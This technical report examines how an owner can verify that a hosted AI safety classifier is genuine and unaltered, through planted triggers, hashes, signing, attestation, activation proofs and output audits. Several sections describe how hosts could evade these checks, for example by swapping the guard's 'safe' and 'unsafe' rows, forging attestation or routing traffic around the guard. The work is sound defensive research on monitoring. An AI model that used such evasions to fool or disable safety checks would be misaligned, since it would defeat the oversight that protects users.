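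The rarity of a guard's trigger string only partly protects the trigger from fine-tuning. The string seldom appears in new training data, but every example there ends in "safe" or "unsafe", so it changes how readily the guard gives the label the triggers depend on. If a host tunes the guard to block fewer customers, most examples will push it towards "safe". If the new data includes passwords and file hashes labelled "safe", the guard will be trained to do the opposite of what its owner intended for the triggers.

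Strings with high scores should withstand fine-tuning better. Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.135 for every input. A string that scored 0.99 would drop to 0.93, and a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. A string that scored 0.70 would drop to 0.24, and the guard would no longer flag it. Before the handover, the owner should check each string's score as well as its label, and do more training on any string that only just passes.

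Planting more triggers makes each one a little less likely to survive. In Li, Yi and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of triggers that survived 40% pruning fell from 90.0% when 10 were planted to 75.8% when 200 were planted. The larger set is still better for a verifier, because about 152 triggers remained instead of nine.

### Distillation

None of these experiments covered distillation, which Li, Yi and colleagues name as a gap in their work. In principle, a student model should not inherit the triggers. It learns from the original model's answers to a chosen set of prompts, and if none of those prompts contains a trigger, it is never trained on the unusual response. An owner could then expect a distilled copy to fail the test as an unrelated guard would, even though the copy had learned most of its behaviour from the owner's model.

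The verifier's own probes could teach the triggers to a replacement guard. A host that wants a cheaper guard could train one on its logs, which hold customer requests and the current guard's verdict on each. If the verifier has sent 20 strings a day for a month, the logs also contain 600 trigger examples with the correct answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach Gemma 2B a signature in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so a student model trained on the logs might pass without anyone having tried to cheat. The owner can protect against this by holding back some strings until there is a reason for suspicion.

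### Retraining from scratch

Unlike every other change, retraining doesn't use the old weights, so a survival rate has little meaning and the outcome depends on the training data. If the owner includes the 20 strings, the new guard learns them again, much as Adi and colleagues' image classifiers learned their triggers alongside their main task. Otherwise, the new guard will match the old answers only by chance.

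Two guards with entirely different weights can both score 20 out of 20, even if they started from different random numbers or are different sizes. A pass is good evidence that a model either descends from the owner's guard or learned from data that included the owner's triggers, but it cannot identify a particular set of weights.

The difference matters whenever an owner trains more than one candidate. Suppose the company trains two guards on the same data in June and rejects one because it misses too many questions about nerve agents. If someone deploys the rejected guard by mistake, it will pass every trigger test. Comparing the files would reveal the error, and so would the fragile strings if the owner had chosen them on the approved version.

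### A year of monthly retraining

Suppose the company delivers the first version of its hosted guard in January, updates it every month, and tests it daily with 20 strings. The company could handle the triggers in several ways.

The easiest approach is to fine-tune last month's guard on new data without teaching it the strings again, but the losses then accumulate. If each update preserves 98% of the remaining triggers, roughly FPEdit's average in Wang and colleagues' tests of full fine-tuning, about 16 of the 20 will work in December, after 11 updates (20 × 0.98^11). If each update preserves 88%, as general instruction tuning did for Cui and colleagues' largest model, about five will work. The real decline might be slower, because triggers that survive one update may be more durable than the rest, but these experiments changed each model only once, so they did not test this. The owner can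 avoid false alarms by counting the triggers that still work in each new version before delivering it, though the test becomes weaker as triggers are lost.

The company could instead retrain the guard from scratch each month and keep the same 20 strings in the data. Every version would then score about 20, and the verifier would never have to change the list. But the host could keep running January's guard all year and pass every test. This is a likely fault, because a careless operator may forget to install an update. The old guard would then lack any later training on new jailbreaks. Reuse would also reveal the triggers, because each string would have appeared 365 times in the host's logs by the end of the year.

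Fresh triggers solve both problems. Each month the company removes the old strings from the training data and adds 20 new ones. The table shows the counts a verifier would see in June if each guard flagged all of its own strings and no others.

| What the host is running in June | The same 20 strings all year | May's fresh strings | June's fresh strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June's guard | 20 | 0 | 20 |
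| May's guard | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| January's guard | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| June's guard on half the servers, May's on the rest | 20 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Another company's guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fresh strings, the verifier can tell which version is answering and can watch an update spread across the host's servers. Each string appears only about 30 times in the logs before it is retired. This requires 240 strings a year, and the owner has to test each one on other guards and train the guard on near misses of it. If the company fine-tunes last month's guard instead of starting again, many old strings will keep working. May's strings will then no longer identify May's guard, but June's will still distinguish it from June's guard.

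A mix of permanent and monthly strings seems best for most owners. Ten permanent strings would show whether the guard belongs to the company's line, and ten monthly ones would show whether it is current. If only the monthly strings fail, the host is probably running an old version, and a polite reminder may be enough. If both sets fail, the host has either replaced the guard or disconnected it.

### From large chatbots to small classifiers

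None of the survival rates was measured on a trigger planted in a safety classifier. They apply best to guards like Llama Guard 3 8B, which is also a generative language model of similar size, but fine-tuning such a guard would use labelled requests rather than instructions with long answers.

Smaller guards probably lose triggers faster. After general instruction tuning, 55.4% of Cui and colleagues' triggers worked on the model with 0.8 billion parameters, compared with about 88% on the two larger ones. The small model also lost more triggers to quantization. This evidence comes from only one small model, which may have represented the triggers' languages poorly, so plain random strings might do better. The experiments also didn't include any of the many classifiers that are even smaller and generate no text.

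A one-bit answer also makes survival look better than it is. Let *s* be the share of triggers that the changed guard still remembers, and *q* the chance that it would flag a string of that kind anyway. The share it flags is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

If a fine-tuned guard flags 30% of all gibberish and retains half of its triggers, it will flag 65% of the triggers. The owner can correct for this by sending near-miss controls to estimate *q*, the rate at which the guard flags gibberish in general, and then solving for *s*, the share of triggers retained. Here *s* is (0.65 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 50%.

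A guard has an easier task than a chatbot. A chatbot often has to produce several tokens in the right order, and sampling can spoil any of them, while a guard only has to keep one score above a threshold. It is hard to say whether this advantage outweighs the constant pressure that new training data puts on the "unsafe" label.

An owner can test in advance how well triggers survive changes to a particular guard. The owner could plant 200 strings instead of 20, then make several altered copies of the model: one compressed to 8 bits, one compressed to 4 bits, one fine-tuned gently on borderline requests and one fine-tuned hard. Counting the strings that still work on each copy would give a survival rate for each change and help the owner choose which triggers to use. If the contract allows 8-bit compression but forbids fine-tuning, the most useful strings are those that work on the 8-bit copy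 and fail on both fine-tuned copies.

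## Weight hashes, signatures and hardware attestation

An owner who can read the host's files can detect compression or fine-tuning without triggers, by checking whether the weight file still matches the original exactly. A cryptographic hash reduces that check to comparing two short numbers, and it detects every change to the file, however small, which no set of triggers can do. However, it is difficult to establish that the answers customers receive come from that file.

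### What a digest promises

A hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It processes the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value, which becomes the digest after the last block. A change anywhere in the file therefore affects every later step, and on average half of the digest's bits flip. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the first eight digits from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25.

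Second-preimage resistance means that someone who has the genuine file cannot feasibly find a different one with the same digest. Guessing at random would take about 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest. Finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, fewer because any matching pair will do. A host that wants to replace the owner's guard unnoticed needs a second preimage. Collision resistance prevents a dishonest employee of the owner from preparing two guards with the same digest, getting the safe one approved and deploying the other.

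The hosted guard has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, so its file is about 16 gigabytes. Assuming a processor core hashes one gigabyte per second, hashing the file would take 16 seconds on one core, or four seconds on four cores working on separate parts.

Suppose someone then changes the last bit of one weight, raising it from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next number that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent. The guard would probably label every request as before, but about 128 of the digest's 256 bits would change. Retraining the guard to block nothing would produce the same kind of mismatch. A mismatch therefore doesn't show how much has changed, which similarity-preserving digests are meant to measure.

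The owner can hash each block of weights separately to find out where a file has changed. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also helps repair altered image classifiers. It replaces 20 of the 32 bits in each weight, mostly with check bits, which locate altered weights and help restore the model when less than 20% of the weights have changed. In one network, this cut accuracy from 73.9% to 58.3% before a further adjustment recovered the loss. A guard with 16-bit weights does not have 20 bits per weight to replace, and an owner who kept the original file can send it again.

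### How developers sign models

A digest helps only if the verifier knows the correct value. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can probably also replace the digest printed beside it. Developers therefore sign the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature covers a manifest, which lists every file in the model with its hash. The files can include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A verifier checks a model in three steps:

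1. Check the signature on the manifest, and that it comes from the expected signer.
2. Hash the files on disk.
3. Compare each hash with the manifest, and reject the model if any differs.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or distils a model should sign the result again.

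The signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. Anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. Sigstore reduces this risk by issuing a certificate that expires soon after signing, and it records each signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically with the uploader's identity.

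Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. A signature protects only users who check it. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate step for the user.

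### Compressed copies and old versions

Many people run models that a third party has compressed. The developer's signature on the original weights does not cover the compressed copy. If the third party signs the new file, that signature shows who made the file but not whether it is a faithful copy.

A verifier could compress the original model again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information this requires in 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them. In a trial on four general-purpose models, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly after supplying a compiler setting that affects rounding and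 a list of the formats used for different parts of the model.

Accepting small differences between builds would be easier, but it would leave room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random edits to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the normal differences between untampered builds. That would be 16 million weights in an eight-billion-parameter guard. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. The guard's owner can avoid this problem by compressing the model in-house and signing the file that the host will run.

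Authorised updates and sabotage both change the digest, so the owner needs a signed list of which digests are approved and from what date. A valid signature doesn't show that a guard is current, because the signature on January's guard will still be valid in June. If the owner signs a new list every month and the verifier rejects any list older than 31 days, a host that has not updated will fail the check.

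### The gap between a file and a running service

A host can hash the owner's weight file and then load a different one. If a remote verifier asks for the hash, a dishonest host can copy the published value without hashing anything. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the file, which requires the host to have the file. But the host could keep the genuine file on disk just to answer these requests while running a different classifier.

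A host can run the genuine file and still weaken the service in many ways. It can move the threshold, alter the prompt or stop calling the guard without changing the file's digest. It can also fine-tune the guard with LoRA without changing the digest, because the extra weights go in a separate file. Anthropic's classifiers would probably have passed a daily hash check throughout the eleven months when they screened none of the contractors' traffic.

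The owner can add the prompt, the configuration and the wrapper's code to the signed manifest. Checking the manifest then reveals changes to those files, but an operator may be able to override them with a setting supplied at startup.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about what it has loaded there. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider can use one to prove which language model it is serving:

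1. The provider starts a virtual machine inside the TEE, and the processor measures (hashes) the software that starts it.
2. That software checks the disk, which holds the program that runs the model.
3. The program hashes the model's weights and compares the result with the expected value.
4. The program creates a pair of keys so that customers can recognise it and encrypt their requests to it.
5. The processor signs a report of its measurements. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published software, and then connects.

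The graphics processor supplies its own attestation report. Outsiders must be able to inspect the program, but the company can keep its safety classifier's weights private.

The third step connects the weight file to the program that answers requests. If the measured software also includes the prompt, the wrapper and the threshold, a change to any of them will show up in the report. The report does not show whether the host sends all its traffic to the attested machine. To address this, the guard could sign each verdict, and the chatbot's software could withhold any reply that lacks a signed "safe" verdict. The verifier would then need to trust the chatbot's software or have it attested too. Attestation also cannot reveal a mistake in approved software, such as a wrapper rule that exempts contractors, because the report would still match.

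### What attestation costs

Four studies measured how much slower language models run in a TEE on NVIDIA hardware: Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), *Confidential LLM Inference*; Cai and colleagues; Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*; and Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

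| Study | Processor and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, language models | 4–8% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100, Llama 3 8B | 15.4% with one request at a time, 2.9% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% at ten requests a second |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, several models | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

(Wang, Waqas and Smith give their loss as 17.7%, but they divide by the slower speed. As a share of normal throughput, it is 15.0%.)

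None of these studies tested a safety classifier. Asad and Grunseid found large performance losses for some services that read long inputs and write short replies, as a guard does. But much of that loss came from encrypting traffic between several graphics processors, and an eight-billion-parameter guard fits on one. With patched software, a single processor lost less than 1%. At the 15% loss found in the other studies, a host would need about 18% more machines for the guard (1/0.85) and no extra machines for the chatbot it protects.

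A guard like Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token, so the delay before that token matters too. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, it rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, a difference few users would notice. Checking the software adds little further delay. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation layer did not slow Llama 3.1 8B beyond the slowdown from the TEE itself.

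### Who the verifier has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the host's honesty with trust in the hardware makers, typically Intel or AMD for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. The verifier also relies on whoever reviewed the measured software. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud provider must be trusted to keep attackers away from the machines, because designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to make trusted execution environments (TEEs) faster.

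Researchers demonstrated several weaknesses in hardware attestation in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that brief physical access to a server can be enough to forge Intel's attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports a way for a malicious host to fake AMD's attestation reports. AMD dated its firmware fix to August and planned to give server makers a further update in December. A customer can also verify a genuine server but send data to a different one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

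Fixing some of these faults requires new hardware, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers unrealistic in the near term. As a partial remedy, Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines sign each chip's unique number, because an ordinary attestation does not show who has custody of a machine. A verifier could then reject a report from a computer outside the organisation's data centres. The extra check took about five milliseconds.

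The danger to a guard's owner depends on where the host keeps its servers. A host that rents them from a large cloud company normally cannot open the machines or change their firmware, so it would need that company's help to carry out the physical or firmware attacks. A host with its own data centre could carry them out without outside help. Even so, a host that wants to save a little money on computing has much less reason to forge hardware reports than an intruder who wants to disable the guard.

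### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows mathematically that a model with particular weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. The owner publishes a commitment to the guard's weights, much as Adi and colleagues did for a list of triggers, and the host proves that its verdict came from those weights. The verifier does not have to trust a chip maker or the host.

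Cai and colleagues describe the overhead of these proofs for large language models as substantial, which is a serious problem for a filter that has to answer before the user sees a reply. A verifier could ask for proofs of only a few verdicts, chosen at random after the host has committed to all of them. If each proof took a minute, checking 70 verdicts a day would take 70 minutes of computing, while checking a million would take almost two years. Because the verifier chooses afterwards, the host cannot prepare by treating test requests differently. But the proofs would not reveal requests that never reached the guard.

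### When triggers are unnecessary

What the verifier can see decides whether triggers are worth planting.

| The verifier's access | Best evidence that the right guard is running | What triggers add |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the servers | Hashes checked at loading against a signed list | Almost nothing |
| Receives attestation from the host | The signed report, if it covers the wrapper and settings | A check on routes the report does not cover, and some protection against forged reports |
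| Receives only a digest from the host | None, if the host might lie | The main evidence of which model is answering |
| Can only send text | No cryptographic evidence | The main evidence of which model is answering |

A company that runs its own guard and worries about carelessness doesn't need triggers if it hashes the guard's files at every start and sends a plainly harmful prompt through every route each day. The hash identifies the model, and the prompt shows that something is still blocking harmful text. Hashing also reveals when an intruder has replaced the weight file, unless the intruder controls the checking program too.

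Hashes alone make it harder to protect against an insider than an outsider. If one employee can change the classifier and also sign the list of approved digests, the altered classifier will pass every digest check, so the company should give those jobs to different people. Triggers sent by a separate team add some protection, because an employee who can sign a new digest still may not know the trigger strings.

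Triggers are most useful when another company hosts the classifier and offers no attestation. An outside auditor who has some of the owner's triggers can then use an ordinary customer account to test whether the classifier has been swapped, without the host's cooperation.

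## Locality-sensitive hashing and statistical tests of outputs

An owner who allows the host to compress the guard might prefer a locality-sensitive hash to a cryptographic one, because it changes only slightly when the guard changes slightly. The owner can apply it to the model's weights or to the numbers the model computes while it runs. A verifier who receives no digest can still compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy.

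### Digests that stay similar

One common scheme uses random projections. It treats the data as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in a high-dimensional space. To make one bit of the digest, the owner draws a random vector of the same length, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Repeating this with 256 random vectors gives a 256-bit digest. Everyone who compares digests has to use the same random vectors.

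Each random vector defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of it the data lie on. Two vectors get different bits only if the plane passes between them. If the angle between them is *θ*, they agree on a bit with probability

1 − *θ*/π

where π radians is 180 degrees. At an angle of one degree, each bit has a 1 in 180 chance of differing, so about 1.4 of the 256 bits change on average. Unrelated vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so about 128 bits differ. A verifier could accept up to ten changed bits and almost never mistake an unrelated model for the original.

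The same tolerance lets through small edits that ruin a classifier. A guard like Llama Guard 3 8B ends in a layer with one row of 4,096 weights for each token it can write, and a token's score depends on its row. Swapping the rows for "safe" and "unsafe" would make the guard approve harmful text and block harmless text, while changing only 8,192 of its 8 billion weights. If the weights are all of similar size, the swap would turn the weight vector by about 0.08 degrees. That would change 0.12 bits of the digest on average, with an 89% chance of changing none. Compression that rounds every weight by about 1% would turn the vector by 0.57 degrees and change 0.8 bits, seven times as many, but would probably leave nearly all of the guard's verdicts unchanged.

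A longer digest would measure the angle more precisely, but any cut-off that accepts the compressed guard would still accept the swapped one. The digest measures how far the weights have moved but not which ones moved, which is what determines the damage. Hashing each row separately would expose this swap, because both rows would turn by about 90 degrees, but an attacker could instead spread an edit thinly over many rows. Liu and Tsai had the same problem when they tried to allow for small differences between compressed builds.

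### Hashing the weights of image classifiers

Most work on similarity-preserving hashes of neural networks aims to find stolen copies of image classifiers. The 2023 survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* describes two early methods. One selects a network's most important weights and builds a digest from statistics that compare those weights with a normal distribution. The other uses trained neural networks to produce two digests, one that stays similar in pirated copies and one used to locate altered blocks of weights.

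Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, also make two digests, but without training extra networks. For the tolerant digest, they keep the largest 1/16 of the weights by magnitude, divide them into segments, and record how lopsided and how peaked the values in each segment are. They add a few numbers describing the network's architecture and encode everything in 484 bits. Two models count as related if the distance between their digests, a weighted share of the bits that differ, is below 0.32.

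Yang and Chen tested eight classifiers with different architectures, trained on small photographs or handwritten digits. Every pair was more than 0.32 apart, although the closest were only 0.35 apart. They then retrained the six photograph classifiers, which recognised things like animals and vehicles, on pictures of house numbers. All six still matched their originals. Models also matched after losing up to about 70% of their weights, as did student models of the same architecture trained on the original's outputs.

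Those results are good for someone who wants to recognise a stolen model whatever the thief has done to it, but they would be bad for a guard's owner. A network's digest still matches after the network has been switched from recognising animals to recognising house numbers. The digest of a guard that a host had retrained to block almost nothing might also match.

The sensitive digest is meant to catch tampering. Yang and Chen divide the larger networks into 450 blocks and put each block's average weight through a formula that turns tiny differences into large ones. After they added random noise to some blocks, the digest located over 99% of them. But it depends only on the averages, so it would miss a swap of the rows for "safe" and "unsafe" if both were in the same block. A cryptographic hash of each block would also detect changes that preserve the average, so a verifier who can read the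 file has little reason to use this digest instead.

Tolerant weight hashes are therefore useful for checking whether an unfamiliar file descends from the owner's guard. They cannot show that the guard still works, and like exact hashes, they do not prove to a remote verifier which file the host is running.

### How TOPLOC checks a computation

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They depend on the weights, the prompt and the input, so a digest of activations is evidence about the computation behind a particular answer. The host has to cooperate by recording them, and the verifier needs its own copy of the model.

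Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed such a digest for customers who rent language models from hosts they do not trust. It works as follows:

1. The host runs the model and reads the activations in its last hidden layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them for each token.
2. The host keeps the 128 largest and their positions. It does this once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens of the reply.
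3. The host encodes the 128 positions and values as a polynomial and sends it with the reply.
4. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the finished reply. It can process all the tokens in one pass, which is much faster than writing the reply one token at a time.
5. The verifier finds its own 128 largest activations, uses the polynomial to look up the host's values at those positions, and compares them.

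Storing a polynomial instead of the points saves space. Two points determine a line, so the line 2*x* + 1 can record the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) with two numbers instead of four. In the same way, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and decoding requires one more two-byte number, so the proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing all the activations would take about 262,000 bytes.

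Large activations are the best ones to compare because rounding affects them least. Computers store each activation much like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent that gives its size. The verifier rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining values differ too much. The table gives the extreme cases from tests on general-purpose language models, which suggest that an honest host should have fewer than 38 mismatched exponents and a dishonest one more.

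| What the host ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model on other graphics processors | At most 20 |
| The right model with other software for one step | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

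Comparing the digits revealed when a host had computed with 16 bits instead of the 32 the customer expected, even where every exponent matched. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. This perfect score is less impressive because they chose the limits after studying the same measurements, but the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a wide margin.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be significantly harder to catch than a swap. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) attribute TOPLOC's trouble with quantization to using the same limits for every model. They compress the activations with random projections, much as in the scheme above, but keep the projected numbers rather than only their signs. With limits fitted to each model, two tokens of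 output were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, though the hardest model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, needed about four.

A host can also cheat by having a cheap model write the reply and then running the genuine model over it to produce the activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that the text and the activations are consistent. This trick saves less money than it seems to, because the host still has to run the expensive genuine model on all the text.

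### Activation hashes for a guard

The trick would fail against a guard if the verifier also compared verdicts, because a guard with a fixed threshold has only one correct verdict for each input, whereas a chatbot can give many acceptable replies. The verifier already computes that verdict while checking the proof.

Comparing verdicts is also necessary because TOPLOC records activations just before the final layer. Swapping that layer's rows for "safe" and "unsafe" would not change the proof, but the verdicts would be wrong from the first clear-cut request. Raising the threshold would also leave the activations unchanged, and only the verdicts on borderline requests would reveal it.

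The storage and computing time look manageable. A guard that writes a short verdict needs roughly one proof per request, so a million requests a day would produce about 258 megabytes of proofs. The owner might recheck a random 1% of them, or 10,000 a day. Ong and colleagues needed 81 milliseconds to check a 13-billion-parameter language model, and at that speed the daily checks would take less than 14 minutes. The larger obstacles are that the host has to install the software and that the owner has to see customers' requests to rerun them. Requests that never reach the guard produce no proof, so the owner would also need an independent count of the chatbot's traffic.

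### SVIP's trained check

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that users can do without running the large model themselves. A trusted platform trains a small network to read a particular model's activations. The host runs part of this network and returns about four kilobytes of data with each answer. The user runs the rest and checks whether the result matches a label computed from the prompt and a secret number. Activations from another model should produce the wrong label.

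Sun and colleagues tested the check on five general-purpose language models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, against six smaller substitutes. It wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of answers from the right model and accepted less than 3% of answers from the substitutes. Those rates are too high to judge a host on one answer, but they calculate that 30 independent answers bring both error rates below 1 in 100,000. Each check took under a hundredth of a second.

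If the check used no secret, a host could compute a vector that passed 99.9% of the time without running any model. Even with a secret, a host that saw several hundred prompts under the same one could learn to imitate the right activations with a model that needs less compute. The platform therefore has to change the secret after 400 to 600 requests and retrain the network after about 200,000 secrets. A guard's owner could also use the check, but would have to retrain it after each update to the guard. The published error rates are for different, smaller models and do not show how often a fine-tuned copy would pass. TOPLOC suits an owner better, because the owner already has the guard and can rerun it.

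### Comparing text with a trusted copy

Some tests work without planted triggers or the host's help. The verifier sends ordinary prompts to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers. Cai and colleagues tried several such tests on general-purpose language models and found that most failed when the model was compressed.

Cai and colleagues first trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a text. In earlier work that they cite, the same approach was right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for large and small models of one family. When they used it to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Sun and colleagues' text classifier did poorly even with different models, rejecting 36% of genuine answers and accepting 59% of those from substitutes.

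Model equality testing compares two collections of answers. The verifier counts how often two answers have the same token in the same place, both within each collection and between the two. It then shuffles the collections together many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. For smaller models, this test detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy answered every request. It did better on larger models, but when the copy answered only 20% of requests, the alarm rate fell to about 5%, the same as for an honest host.

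Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. These probabilities are more informative because they shift when the weights change even slightly. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest software method, but it needs a copy of the weights and a host willing to report the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed reported no probabilities, and five reported them for only one token or the top five. A guard's score serves the same purpose, so an owner who wants sensitive tests should require the host to return the score as well as the label.

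### Honest differences between machines

Every comparison with a reference copy has to allow for outputs that differ even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off, and no service matched their local copy on all 100. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same input over 1,000 runs, also with randomness turned off. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), it is possible to identify the hardware and software running a known model from the text of its replies. An honest host that buys new processors could therefore appear to have changed the model.

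Karvonen and colleagues reduce the noise by fixing the random numbers that a model uses to choose tokens. The verifier then works out which token its own copy would have chosen at each point, and how much higher the copy scored that token than the host's. With the random numbers fixed, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the mismatches were enough to identify a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens. The method needs only text if the service lets customers choose the random seed or turn randomness off.

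The size of each disagreement would be equally useful for a guard. If the host's guard labels a request "safe" and the owner's copy scores it at 0.51, rounding could be the cause, but if the copy scores it at 0.99, something is wrong. The owner can make this comparison without the host's scores, because it needs only the host's label and the score from the owner's copy.

The owner could also run the test on real customer requests, so that it looks like normal traffic. Suppose an honest host's labels differ from the owner's on 0.1% of requests, and a compressed copy's differ on 1%. With 1,000 requests and an alarm that goes off at five differences, an honest host would set off the alarm in about 0.4% of tests and the compressed copy in about 97%. Triggers would probably survive such compression and so fail to reveal it. This test needs many more requests than a test with fragile inputs, but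 the owner doesn't have to search for special strings or replace them after an update.

### One-word answers and the relay audit

Chatbots asked for a random number give some numbers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) uses these differences to identify models. Bruckner asked 165 models in four languages for random items such as a number, colour or city, and recorded how often each answer appeared. Asked 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. The whole survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

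With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the corresponding cut-off it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. These rates are good enough for choosing which hosts to investigate but not for accusing one. If 100 of 1,000 hosts were cheating, the 40-combination test would flag 93 of them along with 66 honest ones, so about 40% of its alarms would be false.

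Bruckner's survey also suggests that differences between hosts are common. He compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed more than the answers from some pairs of different models. An earlier audit he cites found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers incompatible with the developer's weights. Neither result proves cheating, since authorised compression or an update could have the same effect.

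Miao, Huang and colleagues published a sharper version in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). They audit relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other firms' models. The auditor asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, compares the frequency of each answer with stored results from the official service, and combines the five comparisons into one probability. They tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. One audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

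The same data can reveal partial swaps. Miao and colleagues simulated relays that sent a constant share of requests to a substitute model. They then estimated that share from the mixture of answers. When the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 with 2,500. This works only if the auditor has reference answers from the likely substitutes and the relay does not detect the auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model.

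Changes to the settings caused many alarms even though the model stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after a minor change, such as adding a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. A customer who only wants to know which model is running would call these false alarms, but a guard's owner might welcome them, because an altered prompt can weaken a guard as much as altered weights can.

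But a guard model cannot generate a random number, and Bruckner excluded guard and moderation models from his survey. Repeating a question would not help, since the label would normally stay the same. An owner would have to send many different texts and compare the labels.

### Identifying which guard a system uses

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, tested whether an outsider who can only send text to a chatbot can identify the safety classifier, or guard, that protects it. They looked for four open guards, WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. They used two chatbots, one built on Llama 3.1 and one on GPT-4o, and set up 11 systems for each, ten with different guards and one with none. They tested guards that screen requests and guards that screen replies.

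They made no errors in identifying the four guards in either position, or on 36 systems that combined different guards for requests and replies. The chatbot's own refusals, which might have hidden the guard's, made little difference. This is encouraging for audits because it shows that a guard can be recognised through a chatbot even when its owner has planted nothing in it.

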